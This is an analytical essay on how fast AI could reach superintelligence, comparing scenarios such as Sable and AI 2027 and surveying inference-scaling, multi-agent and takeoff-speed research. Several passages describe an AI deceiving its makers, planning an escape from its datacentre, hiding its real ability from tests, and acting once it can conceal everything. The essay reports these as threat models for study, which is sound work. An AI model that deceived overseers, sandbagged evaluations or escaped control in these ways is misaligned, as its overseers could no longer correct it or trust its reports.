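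### How Agent-4 compares with Sable

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at 50 times human speed, and algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. *AI 2027* assumes that a person thinks ten words a second, so in 16 hours the copies together think

300,000 × 500 × 57,600 = 8.64 trillion words.

Sable thinks 1.152 trillion vectors in its 16 hours. If each vector counts as one word, OpenBrain gets more than seven times as much thinking every night as Galvanic got from Sable. Each night's thinking gives OpenBrain about 33 days' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, while Sable's 16 hours produce a new way of thinking and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

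The comparison is inexact because mathematics needs fewer experiments than AI research. But Sable also improves its own methods of thinking that night, which is closer to Agent-4's work. *AI 2027* therefore assumes much less than Sable's story about what a huge amount of parallel thought can achieve, and still reaches superintelligence within the year.

OpenBrain can also run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives an example with 1,000 powerful chips of a kind he expects by 2027. They could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. With the second choice, each copy would finish a long chain of reasoning 30 times as fast, but the chips would produce only about a fifteenth as much text in total.

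### Where *AI 2027* is weakest

The last steps to superintelligence have the least support. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each stage would take human researchers with the same chips and no help from AI. Their median estimates are 4 years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach a superintelligent researcher and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. They divide these times by speed-ups that rise from 5 to 2,000, and their median for the whole takeoff falls to about a year.

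*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, highlights this step. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. A 2,000-fold speed-up therefore requires AI to remove almost every delay in research, including delays from running experiments. The 95-year figure is even less certain, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

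Alexander defends the approach in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that better researchers can get more out of the same chips, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from this kind of algorithmic progress. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration with a fixed number of chips, but it doesn't establish whether the limit is 10 or 2,000 times the normal speed.

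The scenario's notes also contain a mistake about the amount of hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain the equivalent of 100 million H100s in September 2027, which lets it train Agent-4 in about three weeks. Dean forecasts 100 million for the whole world at the end of that year, and an average of 12 million for the leading company between July and September. With 12 million, the training described in the notes (4 × 10²⁸ operations) would take about 96 days, even if OpenBrain used every chip for it. Dean's figures give Agent-4 a quarter as much additional training, spread from August to December. The story could still happen with that amount, but it would need even better algorithms.

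The authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. By the end of 2025, the group had a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old one did.

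### The 2026 scenario

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments prevent a fast takeoff. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it by ten years. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists four principles behind the plan, including a ban on rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.

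The ban fits the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the acceleration comes from AIs doing research, so stopping them from doing it too quickly removes most of the sudden gain. But if companies kept adding chips during the ten-year delay, they would build up a large hardware overhang, and anyone who broke the agreement near the end could have a much faster takeoff than was possible at the start.

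### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Chips or copies | Main route | Length of takeoff | One AI or several | Least supported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's essay (1993) | No number | Better hardware and software | Perhaps days or months | Either | Faster thinking becomes better thinking |
| Bostrom (2014) | No fixed number | All three | Probably fast or moderate | Probably one, if fast | Recalcitrance is low near human level |
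| Tegmark (2017) | Company machines, then rented ones | Better software, then more copies | One day to reach useful ability | One, under human control | A major redesign every 80 minutes |
| Gwern (2022) | Hacked and paid-for computers | More copies, then better software | Days | Many copies of one AI | Scattered computers can replace a datacentre |
| Clymer (2025) | A leading company's chips | Better software through training | Under two years | One main AI with many copies | Skill at checkable tasks carries over to everything else |
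| *AI 2027* (2025) | 200,000 to 400,000 copies | All three | Nine months | Two, one American and one Chinese | Research becomes up to 2,000 times as fast |
| Sable (2025) | 200,000 GPUs | Longer thinking, in parallel | Three years, with a jump on the first night | One | Parallel scaling |

### From a lone program to a company's workforce

In the older stories, the AI usually starts on a small share of the world's computers and gains power by spreading to the rest, whereas in Clymer's and the AI Futures Project's stories it starts on the best chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that earlier takeover stories often have the AI escape from its datacentre, but they consider this less likely, because someone might notice and the AI would gain little. Agent-4 already has 300,000 copies running on excellent chips, and its developer keeps giving it more of them.

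A company's chips are already in use, however, so running more AI researchers leaves OpenBrain with fewer chips for their experiments. It therefore uses only 6 per cent of its computing power to run them. An escaped program in an older story can grow just by finding another computer, but OpenBrain's AIs mostly have to grow by finding better algorithms. This is why the newer stories take months or years and depend so heavily on estimates of research speed.

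The company setting also gives people more chances to intervene. The Omega Team works in secret, and Gwern's researcher doesn't realise what he has made. At OpenBrain, safety staff find evidence against Agent-4, a whistleblower leaks it to a newspaper, and a committee of company and government representatives meets to decide what to do. With China's leading AI company only two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the ending where humanity loses control.

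## How much more can an AI do with more copies or longer thinking?

Using more inference compute on a problem can improve an AI's results a lot, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But the returns diminish, and in many experiments each tenfold increase in compute adds only about the same improvement as the last. How much an AI could do with 200,000 GPUs in one night depends on how it uses them and whether there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

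### Independent attempts

The simplest method is to have many copies of a model try the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Running more copies of a model can make a rare success reliable, but it helps very little with problems far beyond the model's ability. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each try. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in a thousand tries and more than 99 per cent in 5,000. If the chance on each try is one in a billion, 200,000 tries give only a 0.02 per cent chance of success.

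In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in published software, 250 attempts per problem raised a DeepSeek model's coverage from 15.9 to 56 per cent. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt.

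If each attempt had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given fault in that collection, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But 44 per cent remained unfixed, because the chance of success varies enormously from problem to problem. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and later attempts gradually solve harder ones. Coverage therefore often rose with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the formula suggests for a single problem. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

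These models are very weak by 2026 standards. A newer model has a higher p on the same problems, but the same arithmetic applies to it on harder ones.

### Picking the right answer

When an AI attempts a problem thousands of times, one of its answers has to be selected. One common method is to choose the most frequent answer. Another uses a reward model, a second AI that scores each answer. Brown and colleagues tried both on mathematics problems with a small Llama model. When they increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The share for which the selected answer was correct rose much less, from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent with the method that improved most.

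Voting fails when a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that voting also ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so a correct derivation is lost if the attempt containing it doesn't reach the right answer.

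Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula from statistics to say how many independent opinions a group is worth. For N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the number is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, thirty agents are worth about eight independent ones, and 200,000 are worth ten.

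Discussion can make the agents' answers even more alike. In experiments mostly on small models, thirty agents that debated hard arithmetic problems gave answers about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When the agents reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's, the answers were about as varied as those of six. Individual agents corrected mistakes during the debates, but the teams did no better than agents that checked their own work. Mixing different models in one team helped, but a company running 200,000 copies of its best model can't easily do that. The forecast behind *AI 2027* halves the speed of research to allow for shared blind spots, but the loss could be much larger if the copies all work on the same question.

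A model can also read several of its own attempts and reason about which parts to trust. *HeavySkill* (2026) reports that this beat the average attempt on science and mathematics questions and kept improving as the number of attempts grew. But the method depends on the model's own judgement, so it may not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Search with a checker

When a computer can check answers automatically, one right answer among thousands of wrong ones is enough. In mathematics, an AI can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In programming, it can run tests that compare the code's output with the expected result. The AI can also use the errors the checker finds to repair a failed step and try again.

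The checker needs to be more accurate as the number of attempts grows. If one attempt in a million is right and the tests mistakenly pass one bad attempt in 10,000, a million attempts will produce one right answer and about a hundred wrong ones that pass. Lean is accurate enough for this kind of search, provided the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Software tests are often not accurate enough. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results on the same code. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions the organisers listed as correct.

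Much other work can't be checked quickly. An AI can write a thousand plans for winning customers, hiding from its overseers or curing a disease, but finding out which ones work takes time in the real world. Extra copies produce more plans but don't shorten that wait, so the AI has to rely on its own judgement or on slow experiments.

### Longer chains of reasoning

A model can also use extra computation for a longer chain of thought, which gives it a chance to detect a mistake, drop a bad approach or build on a partial result. Companies train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers.

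In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of this training from the effect of writing longer answers. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. He estimated how well the new model would do if its answers were as short as the old one's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to length.

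| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as much text on the first test and more than ten times as much on the second. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that reasoning models do as well on such tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. But all three tests have definite answers. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord notes that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference scaling, works only for abilities with verifiable rewards.

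Longer reasoning shows the same shrinking returns as repeated attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, examines the charts OpenAI used to introduce its reasoning model o1. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation, so what looks like steady improvement takes exponentially more of it. The curves look much like those in *Large Language Monkeys*, where the model made repeated attempts at each problem. Ord guesses that o1 does better than repeated attempts would, but the published charts give little evidence either way.

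People seem to make better use of extra time than AI agents do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses data from METR, which measures AI ability by how long the same tasks take people. A person costs about eight times as much to hire for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. With AI agents, more spending beyond some point barely lengthens the tasks they can complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of equivalent human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.

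Ord's conclusion that costs are rising at the frontier has met strong objections. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* finds that the length of tasks AI can complete still doubles about every three months when spending per task is capped at 1/32 of the human cost. So higher spending alone doesn't explain why newer models are better. But Sable has the same weights all night, and for a fixed model, the diminishing returns from spending more matter more than the falling cost of newer models.

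### What Amdahl's law allows

One line of reasoning can't grow very long in 16 hours, so an overnight run has to do most of its work in parallel. Amdahl's law says how much time that can save. If a fraction s of a job must run in series and the rest divides perfectly among n chips, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose 5 per cent of the work is serial. Eight chips finish the job 5.9 times as fast as one, and 100 chips finish it 16.8 times as fast. With 200,000 chips the speed-up is just under 20, and no number of chips can take it past 20, because the serial 5 per cent still takes as long as before.

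The limit applies to a job of fixed size, and in a larger job, a smaller share of the work may have to be done in sequence. For example, checking a million candidate molecules is easier to divide among many chips or agents than checking ten. On the other hand, the formula ignores the time that chips or agents spend exchanging information, which usually grows with their number.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the serial share for AI agents. The researchers trained a model to work as a team, with one agent in charge of up to eight specialists. On 11 of 12 tests, 26 to 50 per cent of the team's text lay on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that had to follow one another. If that chain can't be shortened, parallel work is at most two to four times as fast as writing the same text in series. The team was about three times as fast as a single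 agent writing the same amount. A larger team might divide some of the remaining chain, but these shares are far above 5 per cent.

### Teams that share what they find

Agents that communicate can divide a problem and avoid repeating one another's work. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) describes a simple version, in which short findings from parallel lines of reasoning go into a common pool and the system removes duplicates. In *Avalon-M1*, the agents use a message board and shared files, and can read each other's work. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model and receive the same reward for the team's result.

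Zarov and colleagues compared these teams with two alternatives. One was a single agent that had to write as much as the eight-specialist team before submitting an answer. The other was eight agents working separately, with another copy of the model picking the best result.

| Test (score in %) | One agent | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists | One agent, as much text as 8 specialists | Eight separate agents |
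|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Finding obscure facts | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Teams did well on professional tasks, which divide easily, and did better with each increase in size. Small teams did better than large ones on proofs and software repairs. Separate agents were best at finding obscure facts, probably because one lucky search is enough and a good find is easy to recognise.

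Most of the improvement came from the extra computation. On the tests where the large team beat one ordinary agent, a single agent that wrote as much as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The large team's average lead over eight separate agents was less than one point. Its main advantage was speed. The team took 48 minutes on an Olympiad problem, while a single agent writing the same amount of text took 132 minutes.

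The longest test, and the closest in duration to Sable's night, consists of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. One agent scored 18.5 per cent, four specialists 19.8 and eight 18.1. Larger teams struggle partly because they spend more of their time coordinating. On long tasks during training, coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight. Models also seem to need training in teamwork, because two other models did worse as teams of eight than alone on 12 of 16 tests.

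The type of task matters even more in a broader comparison. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate parts, teams did up to 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set. That threshold is approximate because the statistical model behind it accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results.

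Mistakes can spread through a team of agents as easily as discoveries. Kim and colleagues found that agents working without checking each other's work amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent reviewed the work. But the central agent has to read what the other agents write, which adds to the work that can't be done in parallel.

Several smaller studies also find limits at modest team sizes. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, report diminishing returns from adding copies of the same model, which they attribute to coordination overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), software teams used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, fits its results with a formula in which performance depends on the logarithm of the number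 of agents times the logarithm of the time they have. The fit is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it sounds, because the formula has them built in.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Those experiments were all much smaller than Sable's run, but a real project has come close to its size. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the agents found a proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying it in Lean. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages.

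This is strong evidence that a company can get an extraordinary result by putting thousands of copies to work on one hard problem. Doing so is also affordable. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens from the whole effort, which included other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

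However, the agents were much less closely connected than the parts of one brain. If 10,000 of them produced all the text, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, so it did about 48,000 tokens of work on its own for every message it sent. OpenAI's staff also gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

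It's hard to say how much of the success came from the number of agents, because OpenAI also used a new model that was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra and replaced it with a further trained version during the run. OpenAI doesn't report testing one agent, or a hundred, with the same total computation. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, so a strong model may need far fewer than 10,000 copies to do remarkable mathematics.

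### Parallel streams inside one model

The agents in these teams communicate in text, whereas Sable's chips share their thinking directly. The closest published experiment is the technique from *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, which combines several streams inside one model. Its developers trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters, or weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and up to eight streams. They found that P streams improve the model's predictions about as much as multiplying its parameters by

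1 + k × ln P

where k is 0.39 for computer code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams are therefore like making the model 1.8 times as large for code and 1.7 times for text. Some test scores improved by more than this suggests. For example, a 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams scored 39.1 per cent on coding tasks, almost the same as a 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream.

If the formula held up to 200,000 streams, using that many would be equivalent to using a model 5.8 times as large for code and 5.0 times as large for text. That would be a useful improvement, but hardly a qualitative change in ability. The estimate assumes 25,000 times as many streams as the largest experiment, so it shows only what the formula implies.

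In the paper's theory, if the streams made completely independent errors, the avoidable part of the model's error would be inversely proportional to the number of streams. Correlated errors reduce the benefit by the same formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna use for teams, so with a correlation of 0.1, 200,000 streams are only as useful as ten independent ones. To get a better law, Sable's designers would need to keep the streams' errors almost uncorrelated or have each stream do a different part of the work.

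### How much of Sable's night is realistic?

Sable's mathematics is now the most believable part of the scenario. Proofs can be checked reliably and often divide into lemmas, and 10,000 agents have already solved a famous problem in under four days. A strong enough model might do something comparable in 16 hours. The same is true of some programming, including writing software that makes an AI run faster, as long as there are good tests that run quickly.

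The results give much less support to a general rise in intelligence. One way to estimate the size of such a rise is to convert inference compute into training compute. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord cites estimates that using 1,000 times the inference compute has about the same effect as using 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. By that estimate, 200,000 times as much inference compute would be equivalent to a little under two generations. A jump of that size in one night would surprise Galvanic. But the estimate assumes that the same conversion holds over a much larger range and that parallel work helps as much as serial work. The law for parallel streams suggests a far smaller gain.

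Neither estimate explains why Sable becomes good at deceiving its makers and planning an escape. There is no quick way to check attempts at either, and teams of agents did worst on plans whose steps depend on one another. No experiment has produced a new way of thinking after an hour of parallel work. Sable would have to get these abilities from its earlier training, or from a method of sharing thoughts that works much better than any in these studies.

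A small gain could still have large consequences if it carries the AI past a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes this objection to the pessimistic reading of logarithmic returns. A $100,000 query may do only somewhat better than a $100 one on a test, but it would be worth far more if it solved an open research problem. In Sable's case, the discovery would have to be a way to think better, and Sable would have to recognise it and use it before morning.

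## Why do some expect a sudden jump and others a continuous climb?

The two sides disagree mostly about the AIs that come just before the first superintelligence. People who expect a jump think those AIs will be far less useful than the superintelligence, so the world will look fairly normal until it arrives. People who expect a climb think those AIs will be nearly as capable and will already have changed the economy. More computing power could lead to either outcome. If companies keep scaling up familiar methods, they will probably see the gains coming, but if someone finds a much better method, millions of chips will be ready to run it and progress could be sudden.

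### Two debates

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump in debates with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. Scott Alexander recounts both debates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Hanson expected AI to arrive the way industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades, each invention making others possible, and no identifiable day when everything changed. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be human brains copied into software. That now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, but his argument about many small improvements doesn't depend on that forecast.

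Christiano made the case for a continuous climb in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one that would have almost as large an effect. As a test of this view, he predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The economy now grows by just under 3 per cent a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year.

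Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", although the world economy has never grown so fast. He put the chance that he was wrong at about one in three, close to the 31 per cent that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave at the time.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, yet only humans build reactors and spacecraft. Evolution selected people who could chip hand axes and outwit one another, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for engineering that evolution never selected for.

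Christiano replies that evolution did not select for engineering ability. Even if a small change could have made chimpanzees much better at technology, it was unlikely to spread until it also helped them survive. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales leap when it finally does. AI companies want useful products from the start, so they should find such easy improvements early.

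Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this reply online. Yudkowsky accepts that aiming for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he thinks evolution still shows that a small design change can bring abilities in many fields at once, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too.

The chimpanzee analogy is a poor guide to speed. Alexander notes that humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. But if the jump happened in the last 10,000 years, when people went from early farming to computers, the same conversion gives about 12 hours. Alexander calls the comparison forced and thinks the chimpanzee example deserves little weight.

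In 2022, Nate Soares applied the evolution argument to safety and predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities start working across many new fields at once while the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. Sable's first night follows this pattern. The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that humans pulled ahead largely because language and culture let them pass on what they learned. Developers already train AIs on that accumulated knowledge, he argued, so they shouldn't expect the same gain again. Part of that gain may still be to come, however, because most current models, unlike Sable, don't keep what they work out during a task.

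### Chain reactions

Christiano argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison he and Soares later used to defend Sable's jump. A reaction dies out at 0.999 new neutrons for each old one but keeps growing at 1.001, so two almost identical designs can behave in completely different ways.

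Alexander doubts that AI has such a threshold. A nuclear reaction constantly loses neutrons, but an AI doesn't lose its earlier discoveries, so any AI that can keep finding improvements is already above the threshold. Progress accelerates only if each discovery comes sooner than the last. That might happen because each discovery makes the AI smarter, but the remaining discoveries may also be harder to find.

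A real threshold wouldn't be enough to make the takeoff fast. If each round of self-improvement multiplies ability by 1.001, ability takes 693 rounds to double, or about 58 years if each round takes a month of training. A sudden takeoff also requires short rounds, or gains per round that quickly become much larger.

Yudkowsky argued for such gains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which tries to analyze the self-improvement loop directly rather than by analogy. Part of it answers the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagines chip designers who think a million times as fast as people, so that they experience a year every 31 seconds. He thinks it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

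Dividing 18 months by a million gives 47 seconds, but no factory could build and test new chips that quickly. The example shows that faster thinkers should speed up research, but not how long they would have to wait for machines and experiments.

Christiano says the loop of AI improving AI has already begun, with people doing most of the work and AI helping a little. If people take about a year to double AI's ability, AI should overtake them when it can also do so in about a year. He asks why AI would instead overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, as he suggests, the takeoff would be continuous but still over within about two years.

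A sudden jump here requires a wide gap between AIs that help researchers slightly and AIs that can replace them. Alexander finds this implausible, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work and need a professor only for the hardest problems. An AI at the interns' level would already speed up research considerably.

### Go and other inventions

Go is the clearest example of AI passing quickly through the human range. According to MIRI, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. AlphaGo Zero improved even faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, above the best human. By hour 40, it had used less than three times as much computation as it had by hour 15.

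Christiano thinks the earlier lack of investment explains much of this. Individual programmers had written some of the best Go programs before Google DeepMind assigned a large team and a lot of hardware to the problem. He expects ratings to look much smoother when plotted against spending. He argues that by the time AI can transform the world, companies will have invested trillions of dollars and found the easy gains. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

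Yudkowsky answers that a crowded industry can still miss the most important idea. The armed forces spent huge sums on weapons before 1945, but only a small part went to atomic bombs. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, somebody could spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

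AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Ten is a small number given that the researchers looked for likely cases, so the result supports Christiano's claim that most technologies improve gradually. But Yudkowsky would choose nuclear weapons as his example, and a general tendency toward gradual progress doesn't rule out another exception.

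Chips have a direct role in Yudkowsky's version of the jump. In the 2021 exchange, he imagines researchers who build a working artificial mind and find that 100 times as many GPUs give them a mind 100 times as large. This resembles the parallel scaling law that he and Soares later gave Sable. As with any hardware overhang, the gain comes all at once only if nobody has already tried the method on a large cluster.

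### Smooth measurements and sudden effects

An AI can improve at a steady rate and still surprise people. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

Gwern made a similar point about GPT-3, an early large language model. Its score on a standard test fitted the earlier trend, but its new abilities surprised researchers. Christiano replied that he would also predict gradual progress on any other measure Yudkowsky proposed, such as money earned or jobs done.

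Yudkowsky rejects those measures for two reasons. First, a small gain in skill can completely change how an AI behaves. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does will wait, because its makers would probably catch it, but it can act once it can hide everything. Second, the AI may be hiding its real ability from every test before that change.

His other reason is regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years, and self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. He therefore expects the economy to grow normally until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission. That pattern would fail Christiano's test even if the technology had improved smoothly. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader suggests watching the share prices of companies such as Google, which could rise long before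 output does.

These objections weaken economic growth as a warning sign, but they don't show that AI itself will improve suddenly. Companies can use a better AI for their own research without a regulator's approval, so a continuous takeoff should appear first in that research.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued for a sudden jump. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent, and expects superintelligence to come from a method that works more like the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a relatively simple core that researchers haven't found yet.

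He thinks progress will be very quick once they do:

- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to about 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he reads in *AI 2027*.
- It would take at most about two years, and a single training run might cover the whole distance.
- A human-level AI could learn and run on something like one gaming GPU.

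If the last guess is right, the hardware overhang would be enormous. The world has more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which could run at least 15 million human-level AIs as soon as somebody published the method. This jump wouldn't require parallel scaling or even recursive self-improvement.

Byrnes expects little warning because he thinks the new AI would learn for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but this AI would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it reached human level, most of the development work would be done.

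Critics answer that the first version of the method would probably be inefficient and might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Companies with large clusters would then have a working version well before anyone could run one on a gaming GPU, and they could combine it with language models in the meantime. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the AI back for years between its first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't see what. His critics think the slow work of making the method efficient would hold it back.

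His figures are guesses based on his understanding of the brain, and nobody has built an AI that could test them. He also expected language models to remain research tools rather than become independent researchers. OpenAI's agents have since settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which counts against that expectation but doesn't show that a more efficient method is impossible.

### Davidson's middle view

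Davidson (2023) modelled the case for a continuous climb in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's mental work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of it. The first milestone would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the product of three quantities:

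effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all the work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as one able to do a fifth of it, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would cover that distance:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
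|---|---|
| Human effort alone, in a simple model | 8 |
| Human effort alone, with more obstacles included | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median when all the estimates vary | 3 |

After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept his median of three years, with an 80 per cent range from about four months to 20 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation, because AI would make software research more than ten times as productive. A takeoff from human level to superintelligence covers only this last stage, so his continuous climb could well end in a fast takeoff.

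Davidson's model assumes that present methods will be enough and that ability rises smoothly with research, so it can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky. Davidson allowed for some kinds of jump only in his final adjustment.

Davidson's dates are also old. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* revisits his model with newer data and calls it the most detailed formal model available. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. With newer figures, his model's median date for human-level AI moves from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

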